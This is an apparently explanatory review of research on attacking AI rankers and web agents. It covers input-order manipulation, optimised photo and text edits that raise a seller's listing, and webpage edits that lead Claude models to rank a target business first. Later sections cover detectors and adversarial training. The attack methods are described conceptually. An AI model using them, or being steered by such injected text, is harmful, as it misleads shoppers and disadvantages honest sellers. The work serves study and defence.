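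A τ of 0.563 means that two shuffles of the same 25 books gave rankings that disagreed on about 22% of pairs. For films, the figure was about 8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that position matters more when the model has less useful information about the items, although they did not test this directly.

Larger models were not clearly safer. Across five versions of the open model Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, the attack moved between 43% and 57% of the target books into the top five from lower ranks, and this share did not fall steadily as model size increased. All five are small compared with leading commercial models, so this pattern may not hold for larger models.

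On MovieLens, an attacker who tried five orders brought 6.7% of targets into the top five, more than half the share reached with 50 orders.

Telling the model to ignore the order of the items did not help. The attack still succeeded for 12% to 13% of targets across five wordings of the instruction. Training the model on shuffled lists lowered the success rate only slightly, to 11.7%. Penalizing the model during training for scoring the same item differently in different orders lowered it to 0.7%.

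That penalty and the position-independent design both made the rankings less accurate. On a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, the original ranker scored 0.829 on MovieLens, the penalised version 0.777 and the position-independent version 0.784. The position-independent design reduced accuracy more on Books, from 0.618 to 0.510. Averaging the scores from 20 shuffled inputs gave an accuracy of 0.848, but took 20 times as much computation. Zhang and colleagues expect averaging to stop the attack almost completely, but they did not run the full attack against it.

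### Who could control the input order

Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker is a client of a shared ranking service who sends a list of candidates and receives a ranking. Rearranging the returned results would often be simpler. Manipulating the input makes sense only if the client cannot change the output, for example because the service shows it directly to users, or if someone will later check that the ranking came from the service.

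A company that runs both the shop and the ranker controls the order of the listings. It could use that order to favour its own products without changing the model or any listing, so inspecting only the model and listings would not reveal the manipulation.

Ordinary sellers may be able to influence the input order, although they do not choose it. If an earlier search step passes candidates on in order of relevance, a seller who alters a photo or description to do better in that step also changes the product's place in the language model's input. A higher place would not always help, since in the MovieLens test the first position was worse than positions slightly further down. Zhang and colleagues kept the earlier search step fixed, so they did not measure how much a seller could influence the order.

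### Altering a photo and its description together

A seller's most direct option is to change their own listing. In *Multimodal Generative Engine Optimization*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. They collected Amazon listings in ten categories and gave the model ten products at a time, with photos, names and descriptions. The model wrote out a ranking for a shopper who wanted, for instance, a good mop.

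Because the ranking is text rather than an ordering by distance, the attack tries to maximize the probability that the model's list begins with the target product's name. It alters the photo with the same signed gradient steps as Zhou and colleagues' order attack, but uses a penalty for large or abrupt changes instead of a fixed budget ε for each pixel. The penalty is heavier on the product than on the background.

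The text part adds a short passage to the product's description. The attack adjusts the passage to raise the product's rank, with penalties for text that reads unnaturally or uses obvious ranking words. The joint attack improves the text with the photo fixed, then the photo with the text fixed, and repeats this over several rounds.

Du and colleagues made each product the target in turn and measured how far it rose on average:

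| Change to the listing | Average rise in places |
|---|---|
| Photo and text edited by commercial AI models | 0.30 |
| Optimised text only | 0.73 |
| Optimised photo only | 1.30 |
| Optimised photo and text together | 2.25 |

Every product in a list of ten serves as a target, so the average starting position is 5.5. Moving every target to first place would give the largest possible average rise, 4.5 positions. The joint attack achieved half of that.

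The results support the claim that altering both parts works better than altering either one. Du and colleagues also say that the two changes reinforce each other, because the joint attack's gain was 0.22 more than the separate gains' total of 2.03. Without a margin of error, such a small difference is weak evidence of reinforcement.

The commercial AI models edited the listing to make it more attractive, without any feedback from the ranker. Their versions often had more fluent text and a cleaner photo than the attack produced, but raised products by only 0.30 places, so the ranker does not necessarily favor a listing that looks better to people.

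The average rise of 2.25 places with the chosen settings includes some photo changes that were easy to see, so it doesn't measure what faint changes alone can do. Some products could rise far only if the photo showed conspicuous flaws, and one such product rose from tenth place to first. Doubling the strength of the penalties reduced the average rise to 1.53 places. Removing the penalty on the size of the change increased it to 2.72 but clearly distorted the photos.

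The attack also needs full access to the model. Du and colleagues suggest that a real seller could compute the changes on a similar public model and use them against a hidden ranker, but they tested the changes only on the model used to compute them. Perturbations for order attacks became useless on a second copy of the same network, so the changes may not work on a different ranker.

### Altered thumbnails and web agents

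*Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks that alter photos and text without access to the target model. The targets are web agents, programs that use a vision-language model to operate websites for a user. The agent had to choose one item from a simulated results page of eight films or products that all matched a general request, so the test measures selection rather than ranking. Random choice would pick the target 12.5% of the time.

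Jiang and colleagues altered a thumbnail using 19 CLIP models, with a random 12 at each step. The attack moves the image's embedding toward that of one chosen phrase and away from that of another, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. It computes the change over many random crops so that the effect survives when the agent's software resizes the image. The attack relies on transfer to other vision-language models, many of which process images with components similar to CLIP.

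In one test, the researchers altered only the thumbnails, to make them more closely match common search terms such as a material or a brand. GPT-4.1, a commercial model from OpenAI, chose the target 18.8% of the time, up from 11.8%. For Qwen-2.5-VL, the rate rose from 6.5% to 25.3%. If this test had about 100 trials, like the main experiment, chance could explain the increase for GPT-4.1 but not for Qwen.

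An earlier attack that used four CLIP models added only about one percentage point on GPT-4.1 and nothing on Qwen. This fits the idea that a perturbation transfers better when the attacker computes it on many models at once, although the two attacks also differ in other ways.

The main experiment compared improved text with improved text plus an altered thumbnail, over 100 trials for each model and task. The table shows how often the agent chose the target:

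| Model | Films: text only | Films: text and image | Products: text only | Products: text and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 59% | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 53% | 56% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-32B | 26% | 32% | 33% | 41% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 38% | 40% | 17% | 21% |

Adding the altered thumbnail raised the rate in seven of the eight comparisons, by at most eight points, and left it unchanged in the other. With 100 trials, a difference of that size can arise by chance, but since no comparison went the other way, the thumbnail probably has a small effect. Jiang and colleagues also used the internal probabilities of a Qwen model to choose which phrases to target, so their results on Qwen are less clearly black-box than those on GPT-4.1.

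The text mattered far more than the thumbnail here, whereas the photo mattered more than the text in the study by Du and colleagues. The attacker's access to the model may explain the difference. An attacker who has the model's gradients can finely adjust thousands of pixel values. Without gradients, the attacker can still test new wording on the agent and keep what works, but has to alter the thumbnail using other models and rely on the changes transferring to the agent.

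When an older method described the target product in superlatives, GPT-4.1 chose that product 70% of the time, about as often as with the more elaborate attack. However, a detector found the superlative text far more easily than the elaborate attack's text.

### Text written to raise one item

Three further studies changed text and used no images. They differ in how much the attacker knows about the ranker and in what the attacker tries to move up the ranking.

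Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, assume full access to the model. Their attack adds up to 30 tokens to a product description, one at a time. To choose each token, it first uses gradients to shortlist tokens that read naturally and make the model more likely to list the target product first. It then computes the exact effect of each shortlisted token and picks one of the best. The attack gives more weight to readability where the model is confident about which word should come next.

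Both goals, ranking and readability, were necessary. With Llama-3.1-8B as the ranker, the full attack gave targets an average position of 3.69. Without the readability goal, the average was 5.01. Without the ranking goal, it was 5.81, which shows that length alone does not raise a description's rank.

In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) attacked the ranker without using internal information about it. Their system, CRAFT, is a language model trained to write a single sentence that raises a given passage for a given search query. Another language model wrote candidate sentences for the training data, and the researchers inserted them at different points in the passage and recorded its new rank. They trained CRAFT first on the sentences that worked best, then on pairs in which one sentence put the passage in the top ten and the other did not. The sentences may hint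 at the query's topic but must not answer the query, and the original text of the passage stays unchanged.

Bigdeli and colleagues trained CRAFT using a small ranker that scores one passage at a time, then tested it on several other rankers, including RankZephyr, an open language-model ranker that processes passages in overlapping groups of 20. The test passages originally ranked between 51st and 100th in the small ranker's list. They rose by an average of 59.7 places with the small ranker and 37.9 with RankZephyr. CRAFT brought 44.5% of them into the small ranker's top ten, but only 19.0% into RankZephyr's.

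The language-model ranker was therefore harder to attack, at least with sentences learned from a different kind of ranker. The comparison is rough because the small ranker's list determined which passages were tested, and RankZephyr may have ranked them differently even before the attack.

Passages from the very bottom of a list of 1,000 rose an average of 742.7 places on RankZephyr, but only 5.6% of them reached the top ten, where a reader would probably see them.

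Bigdeli and colleagues are not entirely consistent about what the attacker needs. They say that the trained system needs no further access to the ranker, but their procedure for using it tries several sentences in several places, ranks each version with a neural ranker, and keeps the best. An attacker would therefore still need to query the target or a substitute for it.

Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) attacked two commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*. A user asks an assistant for, for example, the best hotels or restaurants in a city, and the assistant searches the web and writes a ranked answer. The attacker can edit one webpage that already mentions the business they want to promote, and can see only the assistant's answers.

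SIREN uses a language model to propose edits to the page. The assistant answers the question again with the edited page among its sources, and another model identifies the target's new rank. This feedback guides the next edit, for up to 20 attempts. Each trial uses only one of 23 editing techniques, so the researchers can compare the techniques.

The target reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. Each trial stopped as soon as this happened, so some of these successes could be due to chance. Caville and colleagues therefore retested the successful edits in new sessions, where the edits put the target first 80.5% of the time on average. If failed trials count as zero, the average across all trials is about 40%.

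Text that stated a ranking as fact or presented a ready-made list generally worked better than text that gave the model an instruction, though how much better depended on the model. A filter that looks only for instructions would therefore miss the more effective kind of text.

The three studies compare as follows:

| | Xing and colleagues | Bigdeli and colleagues | Caville and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
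| What the attacker sees | The whole model | Rank order | The written answer |
| Rankers | Four open language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters | RankZephyr and four other rankers | Two commercial Claude models |
| Point of comparison | Two earlier attacks | Six earlier attacks | The answer before the edit |
| Main result | Average position of 2.36 to 5.33, depending on the model and product category | Average rise of 37.9 places on RankZephyr, against 28.4 for the best earlier attack | First place in 62 of 124 trials |

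The figures in the last row cannot be compared to find the strongest attack, because one is a rise of 38 places in a list of 1,000 passages and another is an average position of 3 in a short list of products.

### Whether the gains hold under common conditions

Such results are easier to compare when studies use the same measures. Caville and colleagues therefore adopted the measures of rank change standardised by the GEO-Bench benchmark. Studies can still differ in list length, starting position or model, and these differences can determine whether an attack appears to work at all.

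Xing and colleagues compared their attack with two earlier ones, StealthRank and a method by Kumar and Lakkaraju. The original tests of both methods always put the target product last in the input. Xing and colleagues instead shuffled the products and repeated each test with ten random settings. They give 5.5 as the average position to expect without an attack. StealthRank did better than that in only five of 12 combinations of model and product category, and Kumar and Lakkaraju's method never did.

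The sensitivity to input order that Zhang and colleagues measured may explain part of this. Their ranker tended to give lower ranks to items near the end of the input. If the same was true in the earlier tests, the targets started from a poor position and had more room to rise.

The figure of 5.5 is uncertain because Xing and colleagues calculated it as the average position in a list of ten and report no measurement without added text. One of their examples puts a camera in 11th place, so either some lists were longer or the researchers assigned 11th place to products the model left out. In either case, the true average would be above 5.5, which would make their attack look slightly better and the older methods less bad.

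Xing and colleagues tested text optimised for Llama-3.1-8B on GPT-5.1, a commercial model from November 2025. The targets' average position was 5.76, compared with 3.37 on Llama-3.1-8B. This is no better than the expected position without an attack, and the researchers do not claim to have reliably compromised commercial rankers. On three other small open models, the same text gave average positions between 3.32 and 3.92, so the attack transferred among models of similar size.

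Bigdeli and colleagues also tested six earlier attacks under the same conditions, using the original researchers' code. With RankZephyr as the ranker, three of the six slightly lowered passages that started in the middle of the list. One of these, Brittle-BERT, had raised the same passages by an average of 22.6 places on the small ranker. Which earlier attack worked best also depended on the collection of queries. An attack's success on one ranker or dataset therefore doesn't reliably predict its success on another.

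All these tests also involve only one attacking seller. Caville and colleagues cite another benchmark, C-SEO Bench, which found that one content provider's advantage may not last when several optimise their text at the same time. Only one product can rank first, so most sellers cannot gain if they all use the same method.

### Prepared lists and live search

In most of the studies, the researchers supplied the candidates themselves. Zhang and colleagues built their lists of 25 items and inserted the items the user later chose, because the retrieval step for the Amazon data found only about 1.3% of those items in its top 100. Du and colleagues gave their models prepared product lists, as did Xing and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues built simulated results pages. Bigdeli and colleagues took the top 1,000 results of a keyword search over a fixed collection of passages, then had the neural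 rankers reorder them.

Caville and colleagues came closest to testing a live service. They let each Claude model search the web, saved the pages it found, and edited one saved copy, leaving the public webpage unchanged. They then gave the model the same pages in the same order each time, so any change in the answer came from the edit or from ordinary variation in the model's output.

This design isolates the effect of the edit but omits the live search that a real attacker would have to get past. That search might no longer find the edited page, might rank it lower among the sources, or might filter out the added text. Caville and colleagues mention recent work in which attacks that succeed when text is given directly to a model can fail to reach the model when the text must first be retrieved and ranked. None of the six studies measured how often an edited listing or page would get through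 a live search and still change the answer.

### Promoting one item and setting a full order

The attacks in all six studies, like those on recommenders, are designed to raise or select a single item, which is easier than setting an order. None of the studies reports how often its attack produced a complete target order.

A language-model ranker could in principle give one seller more control over the order of other sellers' products than a distance-based ranker does. A distance-based ranker scores each listing separately, so a seller who alters one of five listings can reach only five of the 120 possible orders. When a language model processes all five listings together, a change to one description could also swap two of the other products, which would remove that limit. But the attacker may not be able to choose which products swap, and the swaps may just as easily work against the target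 order.

The attack by Du and colleagues could be adapted to test this. It adjusts a listing to make the model more likely to write a chosen text, and that text could be a complete ranking instead of a list that starts with one product. This would probably be much harder, because the model would have to write every name in the right place, and the attacker would still control only one of the ten listings.

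An attacker who controls the input order could try to produce a chosen ranking of all the items without changing any listing. They could submit the same items in many sequences and keep the sequence whose output is closest to the target ranking, as measured by Kendall's τ. The results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that this would work better for some products than for others. With films, about 92% of pairs stayed in the same order after a random reshuffle of the input, so the attacker probably couldn't produce a ranking that reversed many of the stable pairs. With books, more than a fifth of the pairs changed order, which would give the attacker many more rankings to choose from.

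## Why a changed order is hard to detect

A platform could detect an order attack from the results it returns, the pictures and text it receives, or the queries an attacker sends while looking for a perturbation. The harm occurs in the results, but they contain the least evidence of an attack.

### No correct order to compare with

A platform can recognise a wrong order only if it knows the right one, and similar products seldom have a single right order. If five desk lamps all match a shopper's photo, a list that starts with lamp C is as reasonable as one that starts with lamp A. The ranker may also give them nearly equal scores, as happened with the white shoes on SnapShop.

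In a query-side attack, the platform also has no results from the original photo to compare against. It could search again with a slightly blurred copy of the photo it received and treat a large change in order as a sign of an attack. But many unaltered photos would probably be flagged too, since even faint random changes reordered the top products on SnapShop.

Lists also change for ordinary reasons. Personalisation can give two shoppers different results for the same photo. When a product sells out, everything below it moves up, and an update to the model can rearrange products with similar scores. An alarm triggered by any change in order would therefore often go off when there was no attack.

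Item-side attacks are somewhat easier to trace because a marketplace knows when a seller replaced a photo and can compare the product's position before and after. A sudden rise doesn't prove an attack, though, because a better photo can also legitimately raise a product's position. The comparison also can't be made for a new product, which has no earlier position.

### Why relevance measures can miss the change

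Search engineers often monitor quality with normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. People first grade how relevant each result is. NDCG divides each grade by log₂(i + 1), where i is the result's position, so that lower positions count for less, and adds up the quotients. Dividing this total by the total for the best possible order gives a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose lamp A is an exact match with a grade of 2, lamps B to E are equally good alternatives with a grade of 1, and X is an unrelated toaster with a grade of 0:

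| List | Total | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | 2.00 + 0.63 + 0.50 + 0.43 + 0.39 = 3.95 | 1.00 |
| A E D C B | 2.00 + 0.63 + 0.50 + 0.43 + 0.39 = 3.95 | 1.00 |
| E A B C D | 1.00 + 1.26 + 0.50 + 0.43 + 0.39 = 3.58 | 0.91 |
| A X B C D | 2.00 + 0.00 + 0.50 + 0.43 + 0.39 = 3.32 | 0.84 |

In the second list, which has the target order from the SnapShop example, lamp B drops from second place to fifth, but the score stays at 1.00. This is because the calculation uses only the grades, and B and E have the same grade. NDCG falls when a rival overtakes the exact match or when a toaster appears among the lamps, so it would reveal many attacks that spoil a search, but not an attack that only rearranges equally relevant products.

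Results from real rankers show the same weakness. Ghosh and colleagues' attack on fair image search shifted attention between groups but left relevance almost unchanged. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem without any attack. Its neural ranker had a perfect NDCG of 1 for the query "famous doctor", but people who examined the list noticed that most of the doctors were European men.

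### Whether people notice a misplaced result

Rezk and colleagues also tested whether people would notice a manipulated result. In late 2025, they held three workshops with 21 participants recruited on their university campus. The participants used a custom search engine for Wikipedia articles and discussed how well it worked. In the last task, they searched for "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. The researchers had added keywords to the title and preview text of one person's biography, which lifted it from 17th place into the top five.

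The conditions favoured detection. The page showed only five results, the instructions told participants to read every preview carefully, and participants had spent the session looking for problems with search results. Even so, they initially accepted the list as genuine, and one commented that the results were "quite relevant". They questioned the biography only after the facilitators prompted them several times to look more closely. One comment was that the preview read strangely and kept mentioning Tylenol, and another was that this might be a publicity stunt.

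The study shows that people can overlook an odd result even when their task is to examine the list. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Rezk and colleagues do not report how many participants noticed the biography or how many prompts they needed. The study also had no comparison group with an unaltered list, so we can't tell from it how often repeated prompting would make people suspicious of a genuine result.

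Rezk and colleagues attribute the oversight to trust in the neural ranker, which had done well in earlier tasks. That is plausible, but no group saw the same manipulation with a ranker they trusted less. Every group also did the Tylenol task last, so tiredness near the end of a two-and-a-half-hour session could have had the same effect. The participants hadn't chosen the query, and someone who needed information about a painkiller might have read the results more critically.

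A biography is obviously out of place among results about a painkiller. A shopper who sees lamp E above lamp B has less to notice, because both lamps match the photo. Nobody prompts ordinary shoppers to look again, either.

### Checking photos by reconstructing them

Since attacks are so hard to detect from the results, a platform may do better to examine its inputs. *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* describes a two-step detector for attacked product photos. First, a neural network tries to reconstruct a clean version of each photo. The researchers trained it on pairs of clean and attacked photos, so it learned to remove perturbations and leave the rest alone. An attacked photo should therefore change more than a clean one, which should come out almost unchanged.

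A second network then measures that change by converting the photo and its reconstruction into embeddings and calculating the distance between them. The network was trained to give clean and reconstructed photos similar embeddings and to place those of attacked photos farther away. The detector flags the photo if the distance exceeds a fixed threshold.

The researchers tested the detector on two sets of Amazon products, with attacks on about half of the photos. The table shows the share of photos that the detector classified correctly:

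| Budget (ε) | Men's clothing | Fashion |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| 16/255 | 94.6% | 96.7% |
| 32/255 | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| 64/255 | 94.1% | 96.1% |

The detector still classified 95.2% of clean fashion photos correctly after the researchers added strong random noise to them, so it was not simply reacting to noise. An adapted version of an earlier detector classified 72.1% correctly.

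Accuracy counts missed attacks and false alarms together, so it gives only an upper limit on the rate of each. With half of the photos attacked and 96.7% accuracy, the false-alarm rate could be between zero and about 6.7%, depending on how many of the errors involved clean photos. At 88.3% accuracy, the upper limit is about 23%.

The smallest budget in these tests is also much larger than an order attack needs. Zhou and colleagues reordered products on SnapShop with changes of 1/255, an eighth of that budget. The detector was least accurate at the smallest budget on both datasets, and the researchers acknowledge that subtle perturbations are harder to detect.

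A platform could avoid the decision by ranking every product from its reconstructed photo. Against Liu and Larson's insider attack with a budget of 16/255, this cut the average increase in the promoted products' scores from 4.25 to 0.12. For clean photos, it hardly affected whether the right product reached the top of the list. But that test tracks one correct product per user, so it wouldn't detect whether reconstruction reorders similar products whose photos are clean.

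### Checking text for manipulation

Language-model rankers need a check on text as well. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, propose a detector for product descriptions and web pages that try to persuade the ranker. A language model reads each text and scores it from 0 to 1 on five kinds of persuasion:

- appeals to authority
- claims about popularity
- artificial urgency
- attacks on competitors
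- a story that leads to the conclusion that the reader should choose this item

The system flags a text when the highest of its five scores reaches about 0.8. Two simpler checks test for unnatural strings and exaggerated relevance. The ranker orders all the items as usual, and the system then moves flagged items to the bottom and records the reason so that a seller can appeal.

Yu and colleagues tested a detector on 1,152 attacks. An automated process had refined each attack until the item ranked first or five attempts had passed. Half added text imitating a step-by-step analysis, and half added text imitating a customer review. The detector found 89.6% of the fake analyses and 96.2% of the fake reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. It stopped 449 of the 467 attacks that had moved an item into the top three.

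These averages combine very different results for products and web pages. On Amazon products, the detector found 97.5% of the fake analyses and all of the fake reviews. On web pages, it found only 50.0% of the fake analyses and 77.1% of the fake reviews, although that part of the test was much smaller. In a further test with six other types of added text, the detection rate ranged from 0.8% to 100%, depending on the type. The detector found only 22% of 1,776 texts from StealthRank, one of the older attacks in Xing and colleagues' comparison.

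The main attacks were much longer than honest descriptions, and a simple length check found 87.2% of the fake analyses and 80.2% of the fake reviews. But length does not fully explain the results, because the persuasion scores still separated attacks from honest texts of equal length.

A more serious concern is that the same model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the attacks, ranked the items and judged the texts, and a model may detect its own style more easily. A larger judge, GPT-4o, agreed with it on 98.9% of flags, but both models come from the same company. The researchers' listed affiliations also include TopCited.ai, which already uses the system.

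A platform could instead rewrite every description in neutral language before ranking. In a smaller test of 240 attacks, rewriting stopped 98 of the 105 that had succeeded, while the detector stopped 104. Rewriting also pushed 4.0% of honest items out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for the detector, and it doesn't identify the manipulated listing.

### Many false alarms from a low rate

A false-alarm rate of 1.2% sounds low, but the number of false alarms depends on how many honest listings there are. Suppose a marketplace checks one million listings, and the detector finds 93% of manipulated ones, the average of its two main rates. The next table shows what happens for different numbers of manipulated listings:

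| Manipulated listings | Found | Honest listings flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93 | 11,999 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 930 | 11,988 | 7.2% |
| 10,000 | 9,300 | 11,880 | 43.9% |
| 100,000 | 93,000 | 10,800 | 89.6% |

With 1,000 manipulated listings, the system would flag nearly 13 honest sellers for every manipulator it caught. Checking all 12,918 flags by hand would take about 430 hours at two minutes each. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Nobody knows how many listings on real marketplaces are manipulated, so the platform would not know which row of the table applies.

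The effect on sellers also depends on what the platform does with a flag. Automatic demotion would put nearly 12,000 honest products at the bottom of their lists. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a large catalogue would still produce many false flags, which is one reason they record an explanation for each flag. The photo detector was tested on about as many attacked photos as clean ones. Attacked photos are presumably much rarer on a real marketplace, so a far larger share of its flags would be wrong there.

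### Looking for runs of similar queries

An attacker looking for a perturbation sends many nearly identical pictures, such as the 200 versions of one photograph in the SnapShop clothing example. A query limit like JD's 500 a day slows the attacker down but doesn't help the operator tell an attacker from a busy customer.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced a way to detect such a search. The service keeps a temporary record of the images it has received. For each new image, it finds the most similar images in the record and calculates their average distance from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the service flags the query. The service can then reject the query or ban the account, as *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) explains.

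The 2019 method uses a threshold that would flag 0.1% of the images in its training set if they arrived in random order. At that rate, a service with a million image searches a day would have 1,000 false alarms daily. The true number could be higher, because shoppers do not send random images. Someone may photograph the same lamp three times or crop a picture and search again, and many people may search with the same product photo. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) lists unexpected similarity between harmless queries as a general weakness of this approach.

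Comparing every new image with every stored one also takes a lot of computation. *Blacklight* (2020) points out that the 2019 method had worked only on datasets of small images and cleared its record after each detection, so it caught only a small share of the queries in an attack. *Blacklight* reduces pieces of each image to short codes and looks for matching codes among earlier queries, which is much faster.

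The most recent assessment comes from Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. They mixed queries from five kinds of attack with 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 stills from camera feeds. The stills resemble each other but are harmless. The test used CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, and ImageNet, whose pictures are closer in size to product photos. The table shows averages over the five attacks:

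| Detector | CIFAR-10: attack queries found | CIFAR-10: flags that were wrong | ImageNet: attack queries found | ImageNet: flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Blacklight*, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| *Blacklight*, tuned for this test | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| New method | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

With its default settings, *Blacklight* found nearly all the attack queries, but up to 42% of its flags were wrong, mostly because of the camera stills. Tuning removed the false alarms but also about a third of the detections. The share of wrong flags would be higher on a real service, where attack queries are probably much rarer than in this test.

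The new method of Lee and colleagues adds a second check. It flags a run of similar images only if the model's confidence in its original answer shows a pattern over time. An attack produces such a pattern because each query depends on the answers to earlier ones. With a series of harmless camera stills, the confidence should vary without this pattern.

On ImageNet, the method recognised an attack after 45 queries on average. If it worked as quickly on image search, it would have interrupted the clothing attack less than a quarter of the way through, but all these tests used image classifiers. A search service would have to look for a pattern in the results instead, such as a list that gradually approaches a new order, and none of these studies tried that. Attackers may also adapt to a detector they know about, as with the checks on photos and text.

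Sellers who test altered photos of their own products should be easier to spot. Cohen and colleagues' attack needed hundreds of uploads for a single product, and few honest sellers would replace a photo that often. A marketplace could notice this from its upload records without comparing any images.

### After the attacker has found a picture

A search service that monitors queries can detect an attacker's attempts to find a perturbation, but not the perturbation's later use. In Zhou and colleagues' promotional-website scenario, each visitor sends the already perturbed image to the service once. The service receives the same image from many unrelated people, as it would with any popular product photo. These visitors are ordinary shoppers, so their accounts have no history of suspicious queries.

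If a service flagged the original search, it could store the attacker's images and block the finished picture when it appeared again. This would work only if the service caught the search in time and kept the images permanently, but the 2019 method keeps only a temporary record.

Monitoring also misses attackers who never query the service, for instance because they have a copy of the model. This gap matters less for order attacks than for attacks that spoil search results, because order perturbations did not transfer between models.

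## Training rankers to resist attack

A platform can train its ranking model so that small changes to a picture have less effect, rather than trying to detect attacks. The usual method is adversarial training, in which researchers repeatedly attack the model during training and adjust its weights so that it also handles the attacked images correctly. Zhou and colleagues call it one of the most effective defences for image classifiers, but found that it could not be applied to ranking without changes.

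Unlike a classifier, which has a fixed correct label for every training image, a ranking model learns only from distances between embeddings. The right place for one embedding depends on where the model has put the others, and those positions change throughout training. Ke (2025), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning*, warns that these changes can keep training from converging.

### Training on images that move as far as possible

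In 2020, Zhou and colleagues built their first defence, the embedding-shifted triplet. Every ranking attack has to move an embedding, so a model whose embeddings move less should resist all such attacks. For each of the three images in a training triplet, the method searches for the perturbation that moves the image's embedding furthest from its original position, in any direction. It then applies the ordinary triplet penalty to the three altered images.

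The perturbation's direction is arbitrary, which weakens the method. Suppose a positive lies 0.5 from the anchor and a negative lies 0.6 away. With a margin of 0.2, the penalty is 0.1, so the model should learn from this triplet. If the perturbation pushes the negative out to 0.9, the penalty drops to zero and the model learns nothing. In other triplets, a perturbation can move an image in among those of another class, and the adjustment then pulls its embedding the wrong way. Zhou and colleagues blame these two effects for the method's slow training and poor accuracy on ordinary photos.

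### How a model can resist attack by collapsing

An alternative is to train on the perturbations that maximize the penalty, but examples that are too hard can cause the model to collapse. Suppose an attack moves the positive to a distance of 1.2 from the anchor and the negative to 0.4. The penalty is 0.2 + 1.2 − 0.4, or 1.0. If the model mapped every image to the same point, both distances would be zero and the penalty would be only 0.2. Training lowers the penalty, so it can push the model towards this solution. No perturbation can move an embedding in a fully collapsed model, but every item in the catalogue is tied, so the model is useless for search.

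Partial collapse is harder to spot because it looks like robustness. Zhou and colleagues also tested a defence that directly penalises movement of the embedding. On Fashion-MNIST, it cut the average shift under attack from 1.531 for an undefended model to 0.022. But another attack, which moves a query towards a randomly chosen image, still reached an average cosine similarity of 0.964 with that image. This is a distance of about 0.27 on a unit sphere, compared with about 1.41 between unrelated images in a well-spread space. Since the attack could hardly move the query, the two images must have been close together from the start. Zhou and colleagues likewise suspect that such a defence can succeed by shrinking the embedding space.

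The embedding-shifted defence gave a more extreme result in their tests on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. With one method of choosing training triplets, it produced a model with an average shift of only 0.013 and a similarity to random images of 1.000. The model's first result was correct for 6.3% of unaltered queries, down from 48.2% without the defence. It still scored higher on overall robustness than the better of the two defences did with the same triplets. A robustness score therefore means little without the accuracy on unaltered images.

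### Pulling matches and non-matches together

The second defence, the anti-collapse triplet, gives the perturbations a definite direction. It leaves the anchor unaltered and perturbs the positive and the negative together so that the distance between their embeddings becomes as small as possible:

minimise ‖f(positive + r₁) − f(negative + r₂)‖

Here f is the model, and r₁ and r₂ are the two perturbations, each within the budget. The training step then applies the triplet penalty to the clean anchor and the two altered images, which trains the model to separate the altered images again.

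Suppose the positive starts 0.5 from the anchor and the negative 0.9 away, which gives a penalty of zero. If the attack brings them together at 0.7, the penalty rises to 0.2 and the triplet is useful again. The penalty cannot rise further, because the positive and negative are then equally far from the anchor and the penalty equals the margin. A collapsed model would have the same penalty, so collapsing would not lower it.

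Zhou and colleagues compared the defences using nine attacks, which they combined into a score from 0 (no resistance) to 100. None of the nine sets a chosen order. CARS is a collection of car photographs, and the budget was 77/255 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets:

| Dataset | Clean Recall@1: no defence | Clean Recall@1: embedding-shifted | Clean Recall@1: anti-collapse | Robustness score: no defence | Robustness score: embedding-shifted | Robustness score: anti-collapse |
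|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.6% | 78.6% | 79.4% | 4.5 | 36.4 | 67.7 |
| CUB | 53.9% | 8.5% | 27.5% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 33.9 |
| CARS | 62.5% | 30.7% | 43.4% | 3.6 | 7.3 | 38.6 |
| Stanford Online Products | 62.9% | 46.0% | 47.5% | 4.0 | 31.7 | 50.8 |

The anti-collapse triplet did better on both measures for every dataset. Much of the improvement seems to come from keeping the anchor clean. When Zhou and colleagues made only that change to the first defence, its score on Stanford Online Products rose from 31.7 to 47.2.

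An attacker can still manipulate a model trained with the better defence. On Stanford Online Products, an attack that tried to move the embedding as far as possible cut Recall@1 from 47.5% to 21.2%. Another attack tried to push the original first result down the list, and that result stayed in the top four only 15.3% of the time. It stayed there even less often on the other datasets. Of the nine attacks, this one is the closest to an attack on the order of the top results.

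### How much accuracy the defences cost

Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, report that earlier defences lowered clean Recall@1 by about 15 to 26 points on CUB and Stanford Online Products. That range fits the anti-collapse triplet, which lost 26.4 points on CUB and 15.4 on Stanford Online Products, but not the embedding-shifted triplet, which lost 45.4 points on CUB and 16.9 on Stanford Online Products.

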